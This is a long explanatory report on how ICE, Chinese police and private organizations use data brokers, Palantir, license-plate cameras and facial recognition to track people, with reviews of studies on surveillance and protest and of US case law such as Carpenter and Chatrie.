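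ICE agents can open these files in a Palantir app called ELITE, which shows people's addresses and criminal records. It also gives a "confidence score" based on how recent and accurate the information is likely to be. The score helps agents decide which address to visit, and a mistake could send them to the wrong family. Unlike Chicago's list or the Offender Management App in Bristol, it does not predict whether someone will commit a crime. Gibbons-Shapiro's brief relies on reporting by 404 Media for this account, so it doesn't independently confirm how agents use the app.

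The brief describes a wider network that ICE has used for hundreds of thousands of bulk searches of driver's license and vehicle data. The network recently expanded to include voter registration and Social Security records. An immigrant who applied for health insurance or paid taxes may therefore have given the government the address that agents later visit. Combining these records could also help officials detect fraud or avoid arresting the wrong person, but agencies originally kept much of this information separate so that people would trust them with it.

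A court has limited one of these links. In September 2026, according to The New Republic, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the IRS had broken the law in summer 2025 by giving DHS confidential information about thousands of taxpayers. The government objected to an injunction that requires the IRS to notify a lower court before sharing data for criminal investigations. The judges found one of its arguments weak because the IRS could file those notices under seal. They also warned that officials who willfully disclose tax records face civil and criminal penalties.

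The ruling rests on a law that protects tax returns, so it doesn't stop DHS from combining other records. A ruling also doesn't guarantee that agencies delete the data they already have. *What Is DHS's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Team (PITT)?*, an article on the video-game site Attack of the Fanboy, mentions a report that ICE received an order to delete Medicaid data on millions of people and sent it to Palantir instead. The claim is secondhand and needs confirmation from court records.

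### Reviewing visa holders' posts

The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" plan, an AI-assisted review of student visa holders' social-media posts, combines monitoring with the power to punish people immediately by canceling their visas. The plan alone doesn't show how many cancellations resulted from something software found.

A DHS official described a less automated process in testimony at the 2025 federal trial of *AAUP v. Rubio*, which concerned the arrest and deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics. The official said analysts had written reports on protesters and taken many of the names from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it considers hostile to Israel. The trial judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

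The testimony shows that the government could find politically active people without forecasting software, because a private group had already compiled the list and analysts only had to look up the people on it. The testimony concerns a DHS operation, so it can't show how the State Department's own reviewers worked.

### Searching Flock's cameras for ICE

Flock Safety has sold nearly 80,000 cameras to police departments, shopping malls, hospitals, schools and other customers, according to Gibbons-Shapiro. Its license plate network lets police in one place search cameras in another, so federal agents can either get their own access or ask a local officer to run a search.

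Tau and Burke analyzed disclosures from police departments and found that Border Patrol for a time had its own access to at least 1,600 license plate readers in 22 states. Some counties also reported searching for plates on behalf of CBP, even in California and Illinois, which ban sharing such data with immigration authorities. Gibbons-Shapiro writes that local officers searched Flock's database for "illegal immigration" before ICE had any official contract with the company.

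These search records are informative only if officers give an honest reason for each search. An officer who typed "investigation" instead of "illegal immigration" would have left much less for reporters to find.

In August 2025, the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had illegally given CBP access to cameras in the state, and ordered the company to stop. Flock told the AP that it had paused its pilot programs with CBP and ICE's investigators "for now". In a June 2026 brief, Gibbons-Shapiro states that ICE has since signed a contract with Flock, but cites no contract document, so this is unconfirmed. ICE may not need a contract if local officers are willing to run searches on its behalf.

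### Staff, oversight and protest

ICE is adding staff as well as software. Gibbons-Shapiro reports that the agency's budget grew from $9.8 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $85.1 billion in 2025. In September 2026, ICE also sought 142 contract intelligence analysts with top-secret clearances, at an expected cost of more than $100 million. Each analyst may be able to watch more people than before, but ICE has not published the caseloads that would show this.

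Whisper stops also weaken the check that comes from people refusing to take part. Suppose a federal agent asked a deputy to stop Nora Vance's car because she helped run a tenants' association. The deputy might refuse if they knew the reason, but if they heard only that the car looked suspicious, they would have no reason to refuse and would stop her for a broken taillight. No public record shows Border Patrol doing this to an activist, but the method would let it do so without the deputy knowing.

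Courts have had more success than Congress in overseeing these systems. They let Schott's lawyers question a deputy under oath, gave Olson the document that exposed the targeting teams and ruled against the IRS. According to Common Dreams' *Democratic Lawmakers Demand Probe Into DHS Warrantless Location Tracking*, ICE agreed to brief Senator Ron Wyden's office in February 2026 on its purchases of location data, then canceled the day before without explanation. In March, 72 Democrats asked the DHS inspector general to investigate, including whether the department had used the data against people for protesting or monitoring ICE. Biometric Update's *ICE use of commercial phone tracking tool draws congressional scrutiny* reported that Democrats on the House oversight committee had sent DHS their own questions in February. DHS has also removed staff from its civil-rights office, according to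 Gibbons-Shapiro.

There is stronger evidence that officials have investigated political opponents, though not that the investigations depended on these tools. DHS used Tangles to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland, Oregon, in 2020, according to an internal report that Wyden published. Gizmodo reports that Flock gave police a webinar on using its system to monitor a "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration. The webinar shows that Flock promoted this use, but not that any department followed its advice.

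The most serious case is in Minnesota. In late January 2026, federal officers fatally shot Alex Pretti, a nurse who was filming them during an immigration crackdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four days later, DHS opened an investigation into labor unions and other left-leaning groups. The government infiltrated group chats and obtained the financial records of organizations that it never accused of crimes. Flatwater Free Press reported that ICE was also using Penlink's products during the Minneapolis crackdown, but it would be a guess to say that investigators used them on these groups.

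Infiltration and financial records are also much older methods than Webloc, and DHS might have investigated the same groups without new software. Protesters still marched through Minneapolis on January 30, but the investigation was secret then, so the march isn't evidence of whether knowing about the investigation would have kept anyone at home. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing the groups' membership and donations after the news broke in August with those of similar groups in other states.

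## China: leaked police systems and statistical studies

Outsiders know about Chinese police software mainly from leaked files and an app that researchers took apart. American drivers have occasionally learned through a court case why the police stopped them, but the Communist Party controls China's courts. Thousands of local governments in China adopted surveillance at different times, so researchers can compare them to estimate its political effects.

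### The police app in Xinjiang

The best-documented Chinese system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Police use it in Xinjiang, a northwestern region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In a crackdown that began in late 2016, the government sent up to a million of them to "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines the phone app that officers use to send information to the platform and receive instructions from it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired a Berlin security company to work out from the code what it did.

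Officers use the app to record details such as a person's height, blood type, religious status, bank account and relatives, all linked to a national identity number. The platform also collects data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones. It tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and draws on records of electricity use and package deliveries. The Chinese government can demand such information, some of which American agencies buy from brokers.

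The app lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who have preached Islam without permission, made an unauthorized pilgrimage to Mecca, returned from abroad, used an unusual amount of electricity or seldom used their front door. It also flags 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs that hide users' browsing. Giving up a smartphone is suspicious too, so a Xinjiang resident who leaves their phone at home to avoid tracking could attract the police by doing so.

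When the platform flags something as abnormal, it sends an officer an "investigative mission" with the person's name, identity number and phone number. The officer questions the person or their relatives, sometimes searches the phone, and records on a form whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation. Officials then decide whether to send the person to a camp. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve every arrest, but Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) found no sign that either was involved. The authorities may bar people they consider less threatening from leaving their home area or entering public places.

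According to Human Rights Watch, the platform appeared to rely largely on simple rules rather than sophisticated prediction. One such rule was to investigate any driver who isn't the car's registered owner. The researchers could not log in or examine the central system, which might do more complex analysis. The code is good evidence of what the police looked for, but it doesn't show how often they found it.

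### The Aksu list

Chinese officials say they need such systems to fight the "three forces" of separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang has suffered serious violence, including a 2014 bombing at a market in Urumqi, its capital. In 2019, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. It defends the camps as vocational training centers, according to Oudtshoorn Courant's *Big data turbocharged repression in China's Xinjiang* (2020).

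A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture in Xinjiang names more than 2,000 people held in the camps in late 2018 and usually gives a short reason for each detention. Radio Free Asia received it from an anonymous source and passed it to Human Rights Watch, which took several steps to confirm that it was genuine. Uyghurs abroad recognized 18 of their immediate family members on the list. The researchers also called a foreign phone number listed in the entry for a woman they call Ms. T, and her sister answered. The authorities had detained Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from that number in March 2017.

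The list gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 percent of the detentions, and none of those entries alleges violence. About four in five people in this group were listed because of a relative, for example one who had shared banned recordings. Only about 40 people, or 2 percent of the whole list, were listed for downloading or sharing such material themselves.

These figures contradict the government's claim that it targets terrorists "with precision", at least in this part of Aksu. But they can't be used to calculate the platform's precision, because the list omits people the platform flagged but officials left alone.

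It is also unclear how much the software mattered. An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that local governments eventually received arrest quotas, and that officers then detained people more or less at random, including drunks and people who argued with their neighbors, and accused them of extremism. Under a quota, officers would have filled the camps even without the software, though it could still have affected whom they detained.

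### What the software did for officials

*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) describes how officials treated the results. This Associated Press (AP) investigation drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from Landasoft, a Chinese company whose software powered the platform. AP reporters checked phone numbers in the files and compared them with public records, according to The Independent. Human Rights Watch had traced the platform to a different supplier, a state-owned military contractor, so the two companies may have built different parts of it.

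The platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week in 2017, and the authorities detained most of them. Administrators in Xinjiang often scored people out of 100, deducting points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. The software was unreliable, and Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people wrongly labeled high-risk. But superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie". When the platform flagged a pharmacist for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan, her boss assumed it was a mistake until he found her name in the system, and then he told her she would end up in the camps.

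AI does not seem to have mainly replaced the people who carry out repression in Xinjiang. The region recruited nearly 100,000 officers during the crackdown, and its government had already sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents at home. The app also monitored these workers by scoring their performance, logging their location when they submitted information and letting supervisors check their progress.

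Officials who refused to take part risked detention themselves. Liu Yuliang, a former civil servant, told AP about helping to arrest a young police officer who had sent many people to the camps before the system flagged him. Software can therefore weaken people's power to restrain a government by refusing to take part, even when the government still needs many of them.

That control was incomplete. The official who described the quotas said exhausted colleagues stopped investigating properly. If the system lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, then record that everything was fine. This protected some residents but also filled the database with the kind of false reports that critics say mislead autocrats.

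### American suppliers and newer systems

Landasoft used to sell i2, an IBM program that helps police analyze connections between people, and its emails show that it later copied the program. IBM also worked with a Chinese defense contractor in 2009 on the Golden Shield, a national network of police databases and surveillance tools. IBM told AP that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, stopped selling to police in Xinjiang and Tibet in 2015, and had no record of i2 being sold to Xinjiang's police. IBM and the other American companies that responded said they had followed export laws. IBM's refusal to supply a customer had limited effect because Landasoft could already make something similar.

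AP's evidence on current systems comes mostly from contracts and interviews. Chinese police were still paying to maintain American servers and software in 2025. Human Rights Watch found a January 2020 contract under which the military contractor also built an IJOP system in Ningxia, another region with a large Muslim population, for almost $43 million. The contract doesn't show how police use the system.

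The leaked Xinjiang files predate today's language models, so they are a poor guide to how well police could now monitor what people think. Landasoft's software sorted people using tags such as "studied abroad", whereas a language model could read their messages and summarize their opinions.

Police also use these tools on people who aren't accused of extremism. The Yangs, a farming family in eastern China's Jiangsu province, have spent 16 years fighting the seizure of their land. More than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to reach Beijing to complain about 20 times in recent years, and masked men have seized them each time, often before they left. According to a charging document, the police spent about $37,000 to stop their petitions.

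### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether surveillance suppresses unrest across China's prefectures, the administrative level between province and county. They matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 to local police contracts with facial-recognition companies.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The study's summary figures imply that 18 more incidents led to roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. The estimate accounts for lasting differences between prefectures and for national trends. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that police were responding to it.

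Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the AI purchases, such as a local economic boom that brought land disputes and money for new equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. If people are protesting in several cities on the same day, a thunderstorm may keep them at home in one of them, and the storm has no obvious connection to the police budget. They used an algorithm to find which combinations of 18 weather measurements, along with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, best predicted local unrest. They then measured how AI purchases responded to the part of unrest that these combinations predicted.

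This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the algorithm divides the data at random, and across 100 random divisions the median effect was 0.24. The published figures are therefore probably somewhat high, though the median is slightly above the simpler estimate of 0.20.

It is harder to find out whether the AI reduces later unrest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues examined how strongly unrest responded to favorable weather in places with different amounts of police AI:

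unrest = a × (police AI) + b × (favorable weather) + c × (police AI × favorable weather) + other factors

Here b is the effect of favorable weather in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, and c is how much that effect changes as police AI increases. In the main estimate, b was 0.92 and c was −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Given the standard error, the reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The estimated reduction was more than half when police had both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no detectable difference.

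Well-run cities might both buy more technology and handle grievances better, so the researchers also looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. Those purchases did not significantly change the effect of the weather, which is evidence that police use of the technology matters.

In average weather, one standard deviation more police AI was associated with only about 0.15 fewer incidents per quarter, compared with an average of 2.4, so the study doesn't show that facial recognition cut unrest by 25%. Police buy AI in places prone to unrest, so the 0.15 figure may understate the benefit to the government. The study's evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that AI helps police prevent unrest when conditions make it more likely.

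Police departments that bought AI hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI can reduce the number of people needed for political control. But the finding covers hiring, not total staff, and Xinjiang's experience was very different. The main analysis also left out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 percent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so its results apply mainly to the rest of China.

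Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data on unrest come from news reports, which miss some incidents, though the researchers argue that China's censors generally allow coverage of local ones. As with any count of protests, theirs can't be used to tell whether people who don't protest are afraid or content.

### Fewer benefits, more arrests

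In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) asks how surveillance changes a government's choice between punishing opponents and keeping the public content. Suppose officials in a county know that many residents are unhappy but can't tell which ones might organize a protest. They can spend more on pensions and clinics for everyone, which gives most people less reason to join. If officials can use surveillance to identify the likely organizers, it may be cheaper to detain them and spend less on everyone else.

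Xu tested this theory using the Golden Shield, which reached different counties at different times. Its first phase connected population databases to identity scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and train stations. If someone on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. This may be how police often caught the Yangs before they left.

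About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005, and roughly 280 finished later. Xu used difference-in-differences to compare how security spending changed in the two groups, assuming that without the new system it would have followed the same trend in both, as it roughly had before 2006. Spending rose 11.6 percent more in counties in the early group. When Xu instead controlled for each county's spending the year before, the difference was 3.6 percent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits. The budgets covered police, prosecutors and courts but left out most of the cost of the Golden Shield itself.

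To study arrests, Xu used the second phase, which installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Lists compiled by human-rights groups showed an increase of 0.08 to 0.10 political prisoners per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13, or roughly 60 more prisoners a year across all the pilot areas. The increase was still between 0.04 and 0.11 when Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is unusually harsh, were excluded.

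In the counties that completed the first phase early, welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county than elsewhere, while security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more. Spending on agriculture also grew less, and there was no clear difference in education spending. The pilot counties with new cameras had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than expected.

The evidence on arrests fits the theory better than some of the evidence on public services. Xu uses farm output as a stand-in for government support for agriculture, and finds that cotton production was about 12 percent lower than expected in camera counties. Xu argues that efficiency can't explain the drop, because city cameras are unlikely to have made rural programs more efficient. But street cameras also seem unlikely to reduce the cotton harvest within a few years. Pilot counties may have been turning farmland into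 towns faster than other counties, which could explain both the cameras and the smaller harvest.

The spending comparison has other weaknesses. It covers only two years after the first phase, and the government had given the early prefectures awards for completing the project well, so their police may have been unusually capable. Most of the data also predate modern facial recognition, so the study is better evidence about databases and cameras than about AI. But AI would strengthen the mechanism the study describes if it made organizers easier to identify.

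### Who buys the technology abroad

Chinese suppliers have exported some of this technology. Beraja and colleagues found that companies became three times as likely to start exporting after they won a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. The companies in their study made 176 export deals. They also developed more software for ordinary customers, so domestic repression may have helped pay for products with peaceful uses.

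Both democracies and autocracies buy surveillance technology, and China isn't the only seller. Beraja and colleagues found export deals using a list of government purchases that covers 75 countries. The list includes Brazil, whose federal police bought Israeli technology to investigate drug smuggling. A purchase alone is therefore weak evidence that a government wants to suppress its opponents.

The effects of buying this technology seem to depend on who is in power. Research on 153 projects by the Chinese company Huawei, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, found that its digital technology made online repression easier in autocracies. Autocrats have more reason to use such technology to find protest leaders and block communication, while an elected government may want it mainly for other purposes. But the research covers digital technology in general, so it doesn't measure the effects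 of AI surveillance. It also doesn't establish the effects in weak democracies, whose leaders face elections but may be able to pressure the courts.

### How far the results apply to democracies

These studies are the most direct evidence so far that digital surveillance helps those in power stay there. They show how a government that already faced few limits became better at controlling people. Because China had no competitive national elections or independent courts to begin with, the studies can't show whether surveillance would weaken such checks in a country that has them.

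The Yangs' case shows the loss of a check on power more clearly. In June 2015, a judge ruled that officials had seized their land illegally. Weeks later, according to AP, police used the Golden Shield to identify human-rights lawyers and detained hundreds across the country. The authorities then told the family that the ruling was being overturned. Surveillance may have made the lawyers easier to find, but the party already had the power to arrest them and influence the courts.

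Some findings could apply outside China. A police department in a democracy could also hire fewer patrol officers after buying facial recognition, or use it to identify protest organizers, though it would be harder to detain them without charge. Human Rights Watch notes that surveillance can erode democratic institutions, but that privacy laws, independent courts, a free press and civil society groups help to expose abuses. An elected leader who cut welfare to pay for policing would also risk losing votes.

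Elections don't always prevent this kind of targeting. Xu cites Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004. It circulated their names among officials in a simple, searchable program. The listed voters' earnings later fell by 5 percent, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

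## Private uses of the same data and tools

The Venezuelans on the government's list lost work and pay. Private organizations can also cause people to lose their jobs, and in the United States they can buy much of the same data that agencies buy. Nobody has measured how often companies, campaigns or wealthy individuals use this data to gain control over others. The evidence consists of individual cases revealed by journalists, a senator's staff, a regulator and hackers, which show only what is possible.

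### Ads for women who had visited clinics

In the clearest case, an anti-abortion campaign combined a broker's phone locations with social-media targeting. The Veritas Society, a nonprofit set up by Wisconsin Right to Life, hired the advertising agency Recrue Media. According to Wyden (2024), whose staff interviewed Recrue's co-founder, the agency's employees used the broker Near Intelligence's website to draw a line around each clinic's building and parking lot. They could then send ads to phones that had been inside the line, including on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat.

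The campaign reportedly ran from November 2019 to the summer of 2022, and the co-founder said it covered 600 Planned Parenthood locations in the 48 contiguous states. The Veritas Society claimed to have delivered 14.3 million ads in Wisconsin in 2020. One phone can receive hundreds of ads, so this is not the number of people reached. Some of the ads reportedly led to websites promoting an "abortion reversal" procedure that has no scientific support.

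A small nonprofit was able to target clinic visitors with ads in nearly every state. Near's chief privacy officer told Wyden's staff that the company had no technical controls to prevent this until the summer of 2022. Nobody knows whether the ads changed any woman's decision. Near also sold location data to a defense contractor for three years, although its website had long said it did not sell to defense or governments.

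### Tracking protesters and union organizers

Some customers of Mobilewalla, the broker accused of copying data from ad auctions, wanted to know where particular people had been. The FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint*, issued in January 2025, alleges that the company drew boundaries around the sites of past political rallies and protests to find the phones of those who attended. The company allegedly did the same for polling places and state capitols, and often worked out visitors' home addresses. It advertised that it could tell whether someone had been to a political rally in the past five years.

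In June 2020, Mobilewalla published a report on people protesting the death of George Floyd. The report gave only group figures, such as the protesters' racial makeup and the share who lived in the city where they protested. But to estimate race, the company had looked up which places of worship individual phones had been taken to.

For one client, Mobilewalla drew boundaries around employees' homes and certain health centers so that the client could "poach these nurses" for a competitor. The nurses might have benefited from this. The company also experimented with drawing a boundary around a workplace to see where union organizers traveled. An employer could use such records to find out which workers the organizers met after hours. Another client proposed tracking two years of movements by people connected with a private lawsuit, including any visits to federal law enforcement offices, which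 could have revealed who was talking to investigators.

The tracking of organizers was only an attempt and the lawsuit plan only a proposal, and the FTC does not allege that anyone lost a job or a case as a result. The FTC quotes internal emails to support some of its claims, but no court tested those claims because Mobilewalla settled. The company said it disagreed with many of the allegations, including that it tracks people based on sensitive categories, according to InformationWeek's *FTC to Ban Firms From Selling Sensitive Location Data*.

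### A priest's phone

In July 2021, Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill resigned as the top administrator of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops. The Pillar, a Catholic news site, had said it had phone data showing that he regularly used Grindr, a dating app for gay men. Boorstein and Kelly (2023) reported in the Washington Post that a Denver nonprofit, Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal, had been using such data to look for priests across the country. Wealthy donors funded the group, which had spent at least $4 million, according to a recording of its president, Jayd Henricks.

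The group's data contained no names. It came from ad exchanges through brokers and covered several dating apps between 2018 and 2021. The group looked for phones that spent several nights at a priests' residence, or that used an app several days in a row in a church building such as a seminary. It then followed those phones to other addresses. Henricks also took the data to bishops, who knew where their priests had been and could help match phones to people.

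Boorstein and Kelly's sources said some of the men behind the project were involved in exposing Burrill. According to LGBTQ Nation's *Priest allegedly visited gay bathhouses. His Grindr data outed him* (2024), Henricks denied sharing information with The Pillar, which said it had bought its data legally from a vendor. Henricks defended the wider project as a way to help the Church, and said he had shared the results only with a few bishops and heads of seminaries so they could have frank conversations. But one of the Post's sources said some bishops felt pressure to act.

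The donors had no authority over any priest, but they gained influence by bringing information to people who did. Burrill is the only priest known to have resigned because of the data, and his bishop put him in charge of a parish in 2022. One source said other priests might miss promotions without learning why. The data could mislead, since it showed when and where someone used an app but not whether they met anyone.

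### Madison Square Garden's list of lawyers

Kelly Conlon took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at Radio City Music Hall in November 2022. Security guards identified her by name and law firm and turned her away, although she had a ticket. Her firm was suing a restaurant owned by Madison Square Garden Entertainment, which also runs Radio City. The company used facial recognition to enforce a ban on lawyers from firms involved in litigation against it. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Working Group on Facial Recognition Technology and Access to Legal Representation* (2023), the ban covered every lawyer at about 90 firms, whether or not they had worked on such a case.

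Without facial recognition, guards would have had to recognize thousands of lawyers among the crowds at several venues. The case is the most direct example of software letting a private company carry out a decision that would otherwise have been impractical to enforce.

The bar association argued that such bans would inevitably make lawyers less willing to sue large companies. The company said it did not intend to discourage them, according to Matthews, in *New York's AG says MSG lawyer ban may violate anti-bias laws*. Neither claim shows how many lawyers turned down a case. At least one firm, Davidoff Hutcher & Citron, dropped its lawsuit over the ban after the case that had led to its exclusion was resolved. Its partner Larry Hutcher said he cared more about letting his colleagues see the Christmas show than about continuing the fight (the ABA Journal's *Lawsuits challenging Madison Square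 Garden's lawyer ban are abating; only 2 remain*).

Courts and regulators did little to stop the company. An appeals court ruled that a state law protecting ticket holders applied when the Garden was used as a theater or concert hall, but not for sports. The state liquor authority charged the company with breaking a rule that licensed venues must admit the public, then dropped the charges in July 2026. The Garden and two other venues each paid $10,000 for an unrelated paperwork violation (Kost, 2026, *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork*). The authority said the outcome was not an endorsement of the policy. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the Manhattan borough president, offered another explanation, that "no one wants to cross an organization that's winning" (Rubinstein and Kilgannon, 2026, *Inquiry Into Dolan's Use of Facial Recognition Ends in Slap on Wrist*).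 The Garden's owner, James Dolan, also controls the Knicks, who had just won the basketball championship.

In 2026, hackers published a large cache of Madison Square Garden's files. One document, titled "Facial Recognition Activists", collected critics' tweets and comments, according to 404 Media's *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition*. A company with facial recognition at its doors could easily go from keeping a file of public comments to banning the people who made them.

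Political pressure may achieve more than the lawsuits. By August 2026, the mayor's administration and most of the city council supported a bill restricting businesses' use of facial recognition, according to Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*.

### Whether competition and lawsuits are enough

Private organizations can't arrest people, and they face competitors and lawsuits that a police department doesn't. Dolan could bar Conlon from a concert hall, but he couldn't keep her from going to court. Companies also sometimes stop sharing data with each other. Two ad exchanges stopped supplying Near after the Wall Street Journal asked them about Near's sales to the government, and Grindr says it stopped sharing users' locations in early 2020.

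These limits are real, but competition mainly protects a company's own customers. The women at the clinics had never dealt with Near, so they couldn't switch to a more careful broker. Competition also does little when there is only one supplier, as with Knicks home games. The bar association worried more about a ban by a hospital system or by the only food store in a town.

People need to know what happened to them before they can sue. Suppose Nora Vance's landlord bought location records for phones in the church basement and declined to renew the leases of everyone who attended the tenants' meetings there. This would weaken the tenants' association without involving the police. The tenants might suspect that the meetings were the reason, but they would struggle to prove it without the purchase records.

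Burrill did find out and sued Grindr, but in April 2025 a Los Angeles judge sent his claims to private arbitration instead of a jury (*Catholic priest ordered to arbitrate claims against gay dating app Grindr* (2025)). Regulators can do more where the law gives them the power. In October 2025, a Norwegian appeals court upheld a fine of 65 million kroner against Grindr for sharing personal data with advertisers, equal to a tenth of the company's global revenue, according to PPC Land's *Grindr pays 26m to settle UK claim over alleged HIV data sharing*.

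### When police act on a private list

Companies and other private groups lack police powers, but that does not protect people when officials act on what these groups find. Canary Mission, a private group, profiled student protesters. Homeland Security analysts took names from its website, and the government had people arrested. The constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, so a private group can compile such a list without a warrant and then give it to an agency.

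In *Wyden Reveals Phone Data Used to Target Abortion Misinformation* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2024), the senator warned that a prosecutor could also use the clinic data to put women in jail, but he did not say that any had. The FTC alleges that when one client gave Mobilewalla the advertising IDs of phones it was interested in, the company returned thousands of the phones' past locations and the names of apps on them, including Grindr. The FTC describes this transfer immediately after alleging that Mobilewalla supplied data for government purposes, but it does not name the client.

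The bar association notes that many stores use facial recognition to exclude people they merely suspect of shoplifting, and that the technology tends to be less accurate for people of color. If a guard calls the police after a false match, an innocent customer could face arrest because of a list that no judge or police supervisor has reviewed. Such scans may have worse consequences for immigrants, a concern that New York advocates raised in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026).

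### Suppliers that are hard to replace

Companies can also gain power over the government if an agency comes to depend on software it doesn't own. New York's police had used Palantir's software since at least 2012 to find connections among records such as arrests, parking tickets and license plate scans. In 2017, they were moving to their own system, Cobalt, and wanted to keep the analysis they had produced with Palantir's. The company gave them a file but declined to provide a way to translate it, saying this would expose its intellectual property, according to people familiar with the dispute quoted in BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir*. The police still had their original records, but without a translation they might have had to repeat years of work.

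The police contract was not public, but Just Security's *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD's Lack of Transparency* describes a contract between Palantir and the city's finance department. Palantir "retains all rights" to its products and documentation, and the contract forbids the transfer of the company's "technical data". Software licenses often contain similar terms, which don't necessarily give a supplier ownership of a customer's analysis. But if "technical data" includes the format in which the software stores that analysis, the customer may need Palantir's permission to show it to an outside auditor in usable form. Babel Street limited scrutiny more directly by banning the mention of Locate X data in legal proceedings.

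ICE's contracts show how one purchase can lead to the next. Its investigators' case system was based on a Palantir product configured for them, according to ICE (2019). When the agency looked for alternatives in 2025, it received more than fifty responses and held follow-up sessions and demonstrations with some of the companies, but it still planned to award the work to Palantir without competition (ICE, 2025). It called Palantir the only company capable of the work and cited the risk of capability gaps and the financial burden.

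ICE gave a similar reason for choosing Palantir to build a separate system, ImmigrationOS. The company's software was already configured for the agency and had security approval, which can take several months to get, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*. If ICE was right that switching would be slow and risky, it had little bargaining power even with fifty potential competitors.

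This kind of dependence lets a supplier charge more or refuse changes. The contract documents don't show Palantir deciding whom ICE investigates, and customers can leave if they are willing to pay for a replacement. New York's police had the resources to build their own, Cobalt, but a small sheriff's office would probably have to find another supplier or stay with the one it had.

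## Laws on selling personal data and on government purchases

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable government searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search. But an agency may not need a warrant if it buys records from a data broker instead of demanding similar ones from a phone company. Critics call this gap the data-broker loophole. Courts could close it by treating a purchase as a search, or Congress could pass a law. Regulators can also block the sale of some of the data.

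### From bank slips to phone locations

The loophole rests on the third-party doctrine, which comes from two 1970s cases summarized in the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in canceled checks and deposit slips, because the customer had voluntarily given the information to the bank and so accepted the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

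The Court declined to extend the doctrine to phone locations in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had obtained records of the cell towers that a suspect's phone had connected to. They had a court order but not a warrant, which requires probable cause (a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime). The Court ruled that obtaining even seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed far more than checks or dialed numbers, and that customers hadn't really chosen to share them, because a phone produces them automatically and is hard to live without. The Court did not decide whether police could obtain less than a week's records without a warrant.

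*Chatrie* answered that question on June 29, 2026. Police had no suspect after a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019. They got a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to find the phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied locations without names for 19 devices, then locations over a longer period for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that none of this was a search, because the data covered only two hours and Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History.

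Six of the nine justices disagreed. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 meters about every two minutes, while the tower records in *Carpenter* placed it within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile. Two hours of Google's records would be enough to show who had attended a political rally. The majority also rejected the idea that people give up their privacy by turning on a feature, since almost everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in.

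The justices left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, but Chatrie's conviction will probably stand because the police relied on the warrant in good faith, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Google has stopped keeping Location History on its servers, so it can no longer answer such warrants. Many other apps still collect locations, and according to the UNC analysis, police would now normally need a warrant to demand customers' locations from Starbucks, for example.

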